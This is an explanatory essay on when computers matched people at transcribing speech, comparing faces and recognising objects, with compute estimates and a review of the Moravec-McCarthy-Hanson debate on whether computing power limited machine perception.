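One Czech person with a severe speech impairment and a breathing tube was unintelligible to eight strangers who heard only recordings. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), researchers built a recogniser for this person's voice. The best of the speaker's assistants still recognised significantly more of the speech than the program did. That assistant was used to the voice and knew what the speaker was likely to say.

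Speech recognition can also fail on whispers, often because of something outside the recogniser. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested commercial dictation systems with error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech. Four of them dropped 26% to 32% of whispered words, while several others lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In one set-up, the Whisper recogniser's error rate rose from 1.0% to 42.9% because a separate program that detects speech had discarded the audio. In another set-up, it rose from 1.2% to 2.1%.

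English is also a favourable case. Chodroff told UZH News that considerable challenges remained in almost all other languages.

### How much computation recognition takes

A rough estimate of running compute needs only the size of the network and how often it runs. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, every time the network processes a slice of sound:

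**running compute = parameters × 2 × slices per second**

Microsoft's 2016 system combined several networks. Four of them, all LSTMs, together had an error rate of 6.0% on calls between strangers, almost equal to the transcribers' 5.9%. Their published dimensions imply about 210 million parameters in total. They processed 100 slices of audio a second, which comes to about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at two operations per parameter per slice.

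The full system, which reached 5.8%, needed much more computation. The networks that Xiong and colleagues timed took about 0.26 seconds on a graphics card to process each second of speech. The card's peak speed was at most about 10¹³ FLOP/s, so these networks used no more than 3 × 10¹² operations per second of speech. Another network, whose time they did not give, would add to this. Reducing the error rate from 6.0% to 5.8% may therefore have taken up to a hundred times as much computation. Neither system's figure includes the search through possible sentences, which ran mostly on an ordinary processor and took longer than the speech itself.

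The recognisers in de Oliveira and colleagues' listening test show how far the computing requirement has fallen. The table counts every parameter as active in every slice, which overstates the computation for Whisper because part of its network runs only when it writes a word or part of a word.

| | Parameters | Slices per second | Running compute (FLOP/s) | Words right, quiet | Words right, noise |
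|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | | | | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet | 18.9 million | 50 | 2 × 10⁹ | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| Whisper Base | 74 million | 50 | up to 7 × 10⁹ | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Parakeet | 600 million | 12.5 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 809 million | 50 | up to 8 × 10¹⁰ | 98.1% | 94.1% |

QuartzNet nearly matched the listeners in quiet with about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s but failed in noise. Whisper Base matched them in noise with at most a few times as much compute. That difference is too small to explain the results by itself. De Oliveira and colleagues point to Whisper's training on huge amounts of noisy speech and its better modelling of which words go together.

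The full Whisper large-v3, the version that beat British listeners, has 1.54 billion parameters. By the same formula, it needs at most 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and probably closer to 10¹¹.

Training took far more computation, and that amount has grown. Drexler estimated that training Deep Speech 2 took about 10¹⁹ operations. IBM trained each of its LSTM networks in about two weeks on one graphics card. A network of that size has about 43 million parameters, and the main part of training went through 700 million slices of sound 14 times. Training takes six operations per parameter for each slice, three times as many as running the network, so the total is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

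Whisper large-v3 was trained on 500 years of speech, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds. At 10¹¹ operations per second of speech, tripled for training, one pass through the recordings takes about 5 × 10²¹ operations, 2,000 times as many as for one of IBM's networks. One pass through Parakeet's 120,000 hours takes only about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

### Earlier or later than the estimates implied?

None of the forecasters who based their estimates on the brain gave a date for transcribing speech, but dates can be calculated from their figures. The first three rows below are based on the assumption that hearing and language need 1% of the computing power estimated for the whole brain. All the dates are based on the same price trend as the 2020 to 2030 window.

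| Basis for the requirement | Operations per second | Date for a personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1% of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ | 2017 to 2025 |
| 1% of Moravec's 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 2013 to 2020 |
| Watts's estimate for locating sounds | 10¹¹ | 2010 to 2015 |
| Microsoft's four LSTM networks | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2009 to 2013 |

Microsoft's system tied with professional transcribers in 2016, four years before the 2020 to 2030 window for the whole brain began. That date is in the middle of the range of dates implied by 1% of Moravec's figure, and the full system's networks used roughly the predicted amount of computation. But other systems needed much less. Parakeet did better than human listeners in noise with about a seventieth of that 1%, and Whisper Base tied with them using less than a hundredth of it. Parakeet used nearly 7,000 times less computation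 than 1% of Kurzweil's planning figure.

Computers matched people at recognising speech well after they had enough power to run the programs that did it. On the same price trend, a personal computer could have run Microsoft's four networks three to seven years before 2016, not counting the search through possible sentences. Computers matched people in noisy conditions even later, although Whisper Base needs less computation than those networks.

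A transcription program does only part of what a listener does, so these low figures do not show that the estimates for hearing as a whole were too high.

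## When did computers match people at recognising faces, and what of seeing in general?

In 2007, the best face-matching programs beat students at judging whether two photographs showed the same stranger. Ten years later, one program outscored the typical forensic examiner, a specialist who compares faces for the police and the courts. Computers have been slower to match people at seeing in general. In January 2026, the best AI model solved about half of a set of simple picture puzzles, while adults solved 94%. By July, several models that could also write and run programs had closed most of that gap.

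### Strangers, crowds and friends

Face recognition covers several different tasks. A passport gate compares a traveller's face with one stored photograph, while police software may have to find a face among millions. Someone who spots a colleague across a dark car park can draw on years of seeing that face from many angles.

People are much better at recognising faces they know. Burton and colleagues, in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), showed viewers security-camera footage of university lecturers. The lecturers' own students recognised them easily. Strangers did badly, including police officers with experience in identifying people. Hiding the lecturers' faces made it harder for the students to recognise them, while hiding their bodies or gait made little difference.

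Most contests between people and programs use photographs of strangers, so they test people on the kind of face recognition they do worst.

### Programs against students

*Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2007) compared seven programs with 49 students on pairs of photographs from a US government competition. One photograph in each pair had passport-style lighting. The other was taken somewhere like a corridor, where a change of light can alter a picture more than a change of face does.

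The programs had to score 128 million pairs, far too many for a person, so O'Toole and colleagues picked 240, half of them easy and half difficult for an older, weaker program. Both faces in a pair were white and of the same sex, which removed the most obvious clues. The students saw each pair for two seconds and rated how sure they were that it showed the same person.

Three of the seven programs beat the students on the difficult pairs, and six beat them on the easy ones. Another group with unlimited time did no better than the students, so rushing does not explain the students' scores.

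The programs were still unreliable. When set to wrongly accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people, the median program recognised only 42% of genuine matches under changing light, compared with a median of 91% under controlled lighting. The programs did better than students because students are not very good at this task either. In *Humans versus Algorithms*, Phillips, O'Toole and Narvekar also found that machines, this time including programs from a 2006 test of commercial products, were competitive with people across changes of lighting.

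### Photographs from the web

The next widely used comparison came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs of public figures. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs. Kumar and colleagues (2009) had ten online workers judge whether each pair showed the same person, and averaged their answers. The averaged answers were right for 97.53% of pairs when the pictures showed little but the face.

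Facebook's DeepFace scored 97.35% (Taigman and colleagues, 2014), which differed from the workers' score by 11 pairs out of 6,000. A year later, Google's FaceNet reached 99.63%, or about 22 mistakes (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015, *FaceNet*).

FaceNet turns each face into a list of 128 numbers, which act as coordinates. Two photographs of one person should land close together, and photographs of different people should land far apart. In training, the network sees three pictures at a time: a face *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. It adjusts its settings until

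**distance(a, p)² + 0.2 < distance(a, n)²**

The 0.2 is a safety margin. To compare two new faces, the program measures the distance between them and classifies them as the same person if it is below a chosen limit. Schroff and colleagues trained the network on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people.

The human score on this test is hard to interpret. Kumar's workers got 99.20% right when they could see the whole photograph, and 94.27% when the face was blacked out and only the hair, clothes and background remained. They may also have recognised some of the celebrities. FaceNet scored higher than 99.20%, but the test is a poor measure of how well people recognise faces, because they can get 94% right without seeing one.

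### Programs against specialists

Phillips and a larger team set a harder test in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018). They gave 20 difficult pairs of face images to 184 people and four programs. The people included facial examiners, who make detailed comparisons for legal cases, and facial reviewers, who make quicker ones. There were also students and 13 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The specialists had three months and could use their usual tools, while the students took the test in one sitting.

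The score is the chance that a person or program rates a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| People | Median score | Program with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| 31 students | 0.68 | 0.68 (2015) |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 0.76 (2016) |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 | 0.85 (2017) |
| 30 facial reviewers | 0.87 | 0.85 (2017) |
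| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 | 0.96 (2017) |

The 2015 program only tied with the students on this test, though it had scored about 99% on the web photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Dating parity from those photographs would therefore put it about two years before programs matched experts on difficult pairs.

The test was short, with only twenty pairs, and individuals varied widely within each group. Averaging the best program's ratings with one examiner's gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings, so the examiner must have noticed things that the program missed.

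Specialists also differ in ways that a single score doesn't show. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers got 97% right on another difficult set of pairs, which showed bodies as well as faces, while forensic examiners got 90% and students 82%. With so few super-recognisers, their lead over the examiners could be due to chance. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. Examiners used the whole confidence scale and agreed with one another more often, which matters when their opinion is evidence in a trial.

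### What the best programs do now

The US standards institute NIST runs an ongoing test of face recognition programs. More than 350 have entered the part that compares two photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a report on the March 2026 results. A program from Iris ID ranked 112th on photographs taken at borders. When set to wrongly accept one in a million pairs of photographs of different people, it missed 1.08% of genuine matches.

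In O'Toole's study, the median program missed 58% of matches, even with a limit on false matches that was a thousand times looser. The gain since then is very large, though the photographs differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress. Nobody has measured how well people do at one false match in a million, because that would require showing them millions of pairs.

People are even less suited to searching a large gallery. In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA announced that it had placed first in NIST's searches of police photographs, which included a gallery of 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). At two seconds a face, one person would need 278 days without sleep to look through that gallery once. A program needs a very strict limit on false matches, because even one per million comparisons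 would produce about 12 wrong names in every search. IDEMIA also reported cutting its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

In practice, the software often produces a short list and a person chooses from it. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* describes a test of this task, modelled on passport offices. Students got 46% right, examiners 69% and super-recognisers 76%. People could not produce the short list without the software, but their final choice can still often be wrong.

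Accuracy falls when the subject isn't facing a good camera. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 in NIST's tests, depending on conditions, but much lower accuracy on surveillance images, where it is also harder to measure. Burton's students did well with images like these, provided they knew the person.

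### Errors by age, sex and region

An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. In 2019, NIST found that the rate of false matches often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs, this rate was highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. The rate of missed matches usually varied by less than a factor of three.

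NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two kinds of error have different causes. Programs miss matches mostly because of bad photographs. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, or it may be at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, because the program fails to distinguish some similar faces, possibly because its training data included too few people from that demographic group. Better cameras would therefore do little to reduce false matches, which are the larger of the two problems.

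NIST now measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is a fairer test than pairing people at random, because an impostor is more likely to pass as somebody similar. NIST's summary tables, last updated in March 2025, show each program's results for its worst and best groups. They also compare women with men, and people over 65 with young adults.

Most people have a related weakness. They are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they seldom meet. So a program with unequal error rates can still beat people on average, but an airport can't infer much from that average about how often the program will confuse two elderly women from the same country.

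### How much computation a face takes

Schroff and colleagues give 1.6 billion operations per face for the large FaceNet network. They count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step, as the first layer of the network shows:

- The layer produces 110 × 110 × 64 numbers, or about 774,000.
- Each number needs 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 multiplications.
- The product is 114 million, and Schroff and colleagues list 115 million.

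With additions counted separately, the network uses 3.2 × 10⁹ operations per face. It needs 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten faces a second, the rate used in the earlier estimates for the eye. A version small enough for a mobile phone uses 4 × 10⁷ operations per face.

| What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Smallest FaceNet, ten faces a second | 4 × 10⁸ |
| The work of the retina (Moravec) | 10⁹ |
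| Large FaceNet, ten faces a second | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Sort images fully as well as people (Carlsmith) | 10¹¹ to 10¹³ |
| The work of the visual cortex, at a tenth of Moravec's brain | 10¹³ |

The large network beat people on web photographs with about a three-hundredth of the computation predicted for the visual cortex. The smallest version needs less than half the computation Moravec estimated for the retina, but it is less accurate. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000, it recognised only about half of the genuine matches in Google's own test, while the large network recognised nearly nine in ten.

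Searching a gallery adds little computation. Comparing two lists of 128 numbers takes 128 subtractions, 128 multiplications and about 128 additions. Searching 12 million people therefore takes 4.6 × 10⁹ operations, fewer than processing two new faces. At 128 bytes a face, the gallery fits into 1.5 gigabytes.

The price trend behind the 2020 to 2030 window implies that a personal computer could have run the large network at ten faces a second some time between 2008 and 2012, three to seven years before Google published it. The same trend implies that a personal computer would have enough power to match the whole visual cortex some time between 2017 and 2025. Programs therefore matched people at comparing faces before ordinary computers were predicted to have enough power for human vision. The network doesn't need most of that power, because it is given a cropped face and performs only one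 task.

### Who was the human in "human-level" object recognition?

In 2015, several companies announced that their systems had passed people at sorting ImageNet's photographs. The human error rate they compared against, 5.1%, came from one man, Andrej Karpathy.

Russakovsky and colleagues describe the measurement in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015). Karpathy practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more, with five guesses for each. A second volunteer labelled 258 pictures and got 12% wrong. Many of Karpathy's mistakes reflected his knowledge or memory of the categories more than his eyesight. He sometimes could not tell apart two of ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds, or forgot that a suitable category existed.

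Microsoft's researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% in February 2015, and Google's reported a slightly lower one within days. Microsoft's rate was only 0.16 points below Karpathy's 5.1%, which chance alone could easily have moved by half a point because it is based on about 77 mistakes in 1,500 pictures. In December, Microsoft's ResNet reduced the error to 3.57%, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. That result combined several networks, but a single ResNet-152 also had an error rate of about 4.5%. At ten pictures a second, it uses 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for human-level sorting.

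Microsoft's researchers cautioned that their February result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. The network had learned from ImageNet pictures, and the test pictures came from the same source.

### Distorted and unusual pictures

Barbu and colleagues built *ObjectNet* (2019) from photographs of household objects in odd positions, such as a chair lying on its side. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these pictures.

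Networks had similar trouble with distorted images. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with one kind of visual noise. The networks beat people on that noise but did very badly on a different kind that looks much the same to a person.

Larger training sets fixed much of this. In *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), Geirhos and another team reported that the best networks beat people on most of 17 sets of distorted pictures. However, the people saw each picture only briefly, and the networks still tended to fail on different pictures than the people did.

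Computers still lag behind people at recognising objects by their overall shape. A September 2026 study in the journal *iScience*, led by Biyu He of New York University, tested more than 200 networks on pictures in which objects could be identified only by that shape. All of them did worse than people, according to Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*. The team varied shape, texture and internal detail separately, and concluded that the networks rely on local patterns, whereas people use the outline. Voss calls the gap structural and unfixable. Tests of existing networks cannot establish that, though these results do suggest that building another network of the same kind won't help.

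### Puzzles for small children

Current AI models can answer questions about almost any picture, so researchers can now test them on far more than naming objects. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles of the sort found in books for children under 12. The tasks include finding which shape casts a given shadow, tracing which of several tangled lines leads to a particular point, counting blocks in a stack and completing a pattern. The puzzles need very little language or outside knowledge.

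Adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and the next best was about 15 points behind it. In a smaller trial, Gemini also scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. It did worst on questions that required examining the picture closely. Adults correctly followed a line through a tangle 89.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for Gemini. They found two identical figures 80% of the time, compared with 14.7% for Gemini.

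The same model had scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. But some of those questions hardly need the picture. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without the images.

Scores on BabyVision rose quickly. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that scored 85.7% when it could use the programming language Python. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists four rival models under the same heading, with scores from 81.2% to 90.5%. With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, measure it or trace a line point by point, which helps it much as a ruler and magnifying glass would help a person. Chen and colleagues had also published their puzzles in January, so developers could have trained later models on them or on similar ones.

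A model that scores 90.5% misses about 37 of the 388 puzzles. Eighty-three of the puzzles involve following lines and paths. If all the misses were among these, the model would get only 55% of them right, so a high average does not show that it has every skill.

*ResVision* (November 2026) reports four models' scores on each skill. Its method changes the size of the picture given to a model so that the model can examine details while still processing the whole picture.

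| Skill | Puzzles | Models alone | Models with ResVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 163 | 42% | 78% |
| Recognising patterns | 51 | 64% | 90% |
| Judging space and depth | 91 | 40% | 68% |
| Following lines and paths | 83 | 40% | 51% |
| All puzzles | 388 | 44% | 72% |

The models were the same in both columns, so much of their trouble with fine detail must have come from the way they received the picture. They improved least at following a line, perhaps because seeing each part of the line clearly is not enough. The viewer also has to remember which line it was following at every crossing.

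### What people still do better

In late 2026, people are still better than computers at following lines through a tangle, judging space and depth, and recognising an object from its outline alone. The evidence is strongest for outlines, where every network in a large study did worse than people. The evidence for the other two tasks comes mainly from models that could not run Python, and the best models that can run it may be much closer to people.

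Computers probably also trail people at counting objects in pictures. *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, a June 2026 test by Roboflow, a company that sells vision software, gave 67 picture tasks to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The model passed all 14 tasks that involved understanding objects but only 3 of the 10 that involved counting them. Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, but most adults would expect to do better at counting the objects in an ordinary photograph.

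Models rank differently depending on the tasks chosen. In Roboflow's test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed six more tasks than Claude Fable 5. The same month, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that Google's models could not. In Roboflow's later *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's newer model averaged 83.4% across five kinds of vision task and Claude averaged 74.7%.

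Reading scientific images is also far from solved, but the human level is unknown. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 such tasks, three times each, in November. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64% and got 103 tasks right on all three attempts. Inspecting the images for longer did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one point higher. Most people could not answer these questions without training in the science, so a fair human score would have to come from specialists in each field.

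## Was computing power what held machine perception back?

Programs have matched people at transcribing telephone calls and comparing faces. According to the price trend behind the 2020 to 2030 window, a personal computer could have run those programs three to seven years before anyone built them, so a lack of power to run them cannot have been the only obstacle. Somebody also had to find the right programs, which can take far more computation than running them. Since 1976, Moravec and his critics have argued about how much faster computers help with that search.

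### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster computers. For thirty years they hardly got any, because they bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones:

| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good part of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | Up to about $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
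| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | Not named | Not given | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | Not named | Not given | 500 MIPS |

Programs improved as computers became more powerful. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon program called Sphinx II could transcribe speech from any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words, using a 15 MIPS workstation and another 100 MIPS of special circuits. Mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s they were driving across the country.

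The timing alone proves little, since researchers also gained better methods and more recordings in those years. Moravec's comparison with chess is better evidence. Computer companies lent machines for chess, so it never went through the thirty years at 1 MIPS. IBM's chess program of 1958 "played atrociously", and its successor beat the world champion in 1997. Moravec attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. By his account, most of AI made little progress over the same decades.

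But chess has exact rules, so a program can use extra speed to look further ahead. In the 1970s it was much less clear how a vision program should use it.

### McCarthy's two-day picture

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, raised this problem as soon as he read the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force methods that would solve most AI problems if computers were fast enough, a claim McCarthy called "simply false".

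McCarthy then used Moravec's figures to propose a test. At 160 seconds for each of the thousand operations that Moravec assumed, a PDP-10 should fully process a picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy put the time on the newer KL-10 at 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

A slow computer can carry out the same steps as a fast one, given enough time and memory. If machine vision had lacked only speed, Moravec could have started a program on Friday evening and had a full description of a picture by Monday, but he had no program that could do this.

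Limited memory does not explain the failure. By the essay's figures, the PDP-10's main memory held 9.4 million bits, barely more than a single picture of a million points at eight bits each, so a program would have had to keep its intermediate results on disk. At the disk speed Moravec gives, copying a picture took just over a second, which added little to the 160 seconds of computing.

McCarthy believed that the computers of 1976, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. Moravec recalled that McCarthy used to joke that the missing theory would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

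### Why one run is not enough

The best answer to McCarthy is that nobody writes a working vision program at the first attempt. Moravec had already made this point in his essay. With more computing power, researchers could compare rival methods by experiment, and the results would often suggest improvements. He thought AI needed "a stronger experimental base", and complained that its leading figures treated it like theoretical physics. He noted that aircraft designers refined their wings most effectively after they had some experience with poor aeroplanes.

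At two days a picture, a PDP-10 with a single user can process about 200 pictures a year, so testing one change to the program on a thousand pictures would take five years. In his 1998 paper, Moravec gives the same reason for the lack of evidence from vision programs that need more than 10,000 MIPS: "research careers are too short".

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, shows how McCarthy and Moravec could both be right. It takes 0.77 billion operations to classify a picture, which a computer doing a million operations a second could have finished in 13 minutes, if it had enough memory. McCarthy's machines were therefore fast enough to show a useful kind of image recognition, given the right program. But training AlexNet took 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the same computer more than 8,000 years. Even a computer running at 500 MIPS, the speed Moravec gives for 1998, would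 have needed 17 years.

Better ideas alone would not have closed that gap. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the training computation, but that training would still have taken about 190 years on a 1976 computer. A very different method might have needed far less computation, but nobody has found one, even though researchers with slow computers had a strong reason to look.

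### Whose computer sets the pace?

In his 1998 comments, Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to limit progress in AI. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. If it depends on the most powerful computer available to anyone in AI, then Moravec had to show that the power of that computer had also stayed flat.

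Moravec needed to be clearer. He writes that AI programs had 1 MIPS in 1990, but also that good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, "as widely available computers reached 10 MIPS".

Hanson mentioned the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, which he thought AI researchers had used before 1990. Moravec replied that it had been little help. He had spent part of 1992 at the company that made it, trying half a dozen ways to fit a robot's mapping program onto 4,096 processors. The processors lost so much time passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer ran at 20. He also said that all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer.

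Moravec also calculated that Hanson's proposal to take the equipment from 99% of AI laboratories and give it to the other 1% would make each of those a hundred times as powerful, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that a tenth of the money for a hundredth of the people would still mean ten times as much funding per person, so by Moravec's logic AI should still arrive sooner.

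Moravec then conceded that if a few researchers got enormous computing power overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". But he still thought computing power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of 1998.

### Fewer researchers with larger machines

Four days later, Moravec put his intuition into a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer with its support. The computer has 100 MIPS in the first year, its power doubles every year at the same price, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. He starts with 1,000 researchers, then fires some and gives the rest bigger machines. The last column multiplies his staff numbers by his dates:

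| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year AI arrives | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS at the start | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | Twice as much | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 | 140 |

Firing 99% of the researchers saves only six years, because each doubling of power is worth just one year. The ten who remain must make every necessary discovery in 140 researcher-years, when the original staff had 20,000. Moravec did not believe they could. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". (He was also slightly unfair to the small teams. His budget of $200 million a year would give each of the ten nearly $20 million, but he allowed $10 million for each supercomputer. The rest would bring the date forward by up to another year.)

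Hanson called this the start of a model. To complete it, Moravec needed an economist's production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers can do with a given amount of computing power. He also needed to know how many experiments AI requires. Without these, nobody can tell which row of the table is realistic. Hanson added that if many researchers could work as efficiently as a few, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

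That plan sounds absurd because discoveries build on one another and take time. Moravec agreed that ten people could not do enough trial and error, so his predicted date depended on the amount of research as well as on the hardware.

### Power or knowledge?

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec had shown that progress followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought a lack of computing power was holding the fields back. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress in the fields Moravec chose is therefore weak evidence about progress on those other problems.

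This is a serious objection to a forecast of general intelligence, but it comes close to supporting Moravec's argument about seeing and hearing. The researchers who avoided vision and speech did so because they believed those fields needed faster computers.

The estimates may understate how much knowledge perception needs. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II speech recognizer learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. In a reply to Hanson, Moravec said that human intuition needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed that larger systems would need much more data than anyone had yet collected, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay to collect it.

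Włodzisław Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, offered Japan's "fifth generation" project as a counterexample. The project had measured its planned machines in logical inferences per second, and "not much came out of it". Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while by his estimate the computers used for AI had been a hundred million times too weak. His comparison suggests that AI cannot succeed with far too little computing power, which is compatible with Duch's point that speed alone is not enough.

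Learning from examples has since made it harder to separate a lack of computing power from a lack of knowledge. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a simulation in which 10 out of 1,000 possible factors determine a result. A model built with knowledge of which 10 matter reaches a given accuracy after 15 observations. One that must consider all 1,000 needs 1,500 observations, or 175 if it uses a standard technique that excludes most factors. That technique reduces the data needed much more than it reduces the computation.

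They also tested an "expert" model, for which someone had picked nine factors correctly and one wrongly. It learned quickly but then stopped improving, and with enough data the model that considered everything overtook it. Like that expert, designers of vision programs had long chosen what their programs should consider. Switching to programs that learned what mattered required many more examples and much more computing power.

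### What graphics processors changed

In 2009, according to Thompson and colleagues, deep networks were still too slow for large-scale use. Researchers had to make the networks smaller or train them on fewer examples. That year, some of them moved the work onto graphics processors, chips designed to draw images for video games, and made it 5 to 15 times faster. By 2012 the work ran more than 35 times faster, though this figure comes from a guide by NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

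AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics processors. If ordinary processors were 35 times slower, the same training would have taken six or seven months on two of them. Graphics processors therefore let a team try a new design every week instead of two a year, and so learn far more. They supplied the computing power Moravec had asked for in 1976.

Researchers got a 35-fold gain, or about five doublings, within a few years by switching to a different kind of chip instead of following the price trend for ordinary computers. In the 1998 exchange, Moravec had named graphics hardware as a good example of specialised circuits, but he suspected that their advantage "may be fleeting" because general-purpose computers had always caught up before.

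After 2012, laboratories also spent much more. A leading image network of 2017 took more than ten days to train on eight graphics processors, and one of 2019 took six days on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips. The 2019 network used roughly 500 times as many chip-days as AlexNet, before counting any improvement in the chips. Moravec had not expected such spending. He told another commentator that a crash programme would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody with that kind of money saw enough need for it. A forecast based on falling prices and a fixed budget would therefore have predicted the progress of the 2010s too late.

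The history of neural networks also counts against McCarthy's view that theory was mainly what was missing. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the first ones, warned in 1960 that larger networks would soon overburden an ordinary computer. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks had severe limits, but noted that longer chains of units could get around one of them. Thompson and colleagues say that researchers dropped much of this work because they lacked the computing power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks emphasizes persistence more, and describes sixty years of research that people declared dead many times. Neither account rules out a role for new ideas. Rosenblatt's network had three layers, and nobody in 1960 knew how to train anything like AlexNet.

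### How closely accuracy followed computation

Thompson and colleagues also used 1,058 research papers to measure the link between computing power and results. They looked at speech recognition but got no result, because too few papers on it reported the amount of computation used.

For image classification, they compared each network's error rate on ImageNet with the number of operations it uses on one picture. Differences in computation explained 43% of the variation in performance. Adding the date, as a rough measure of better methods, explained another 12%. Their fitted relation is:

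**computation needed is proportional to (1 ÷ error rate)⁹**

Halving the error rate therefore takes about 500 (2⁹) times as much computation, with a 95% range of 128 to about 15,000 times. Doubling the computation removes only about 7% of the errors.

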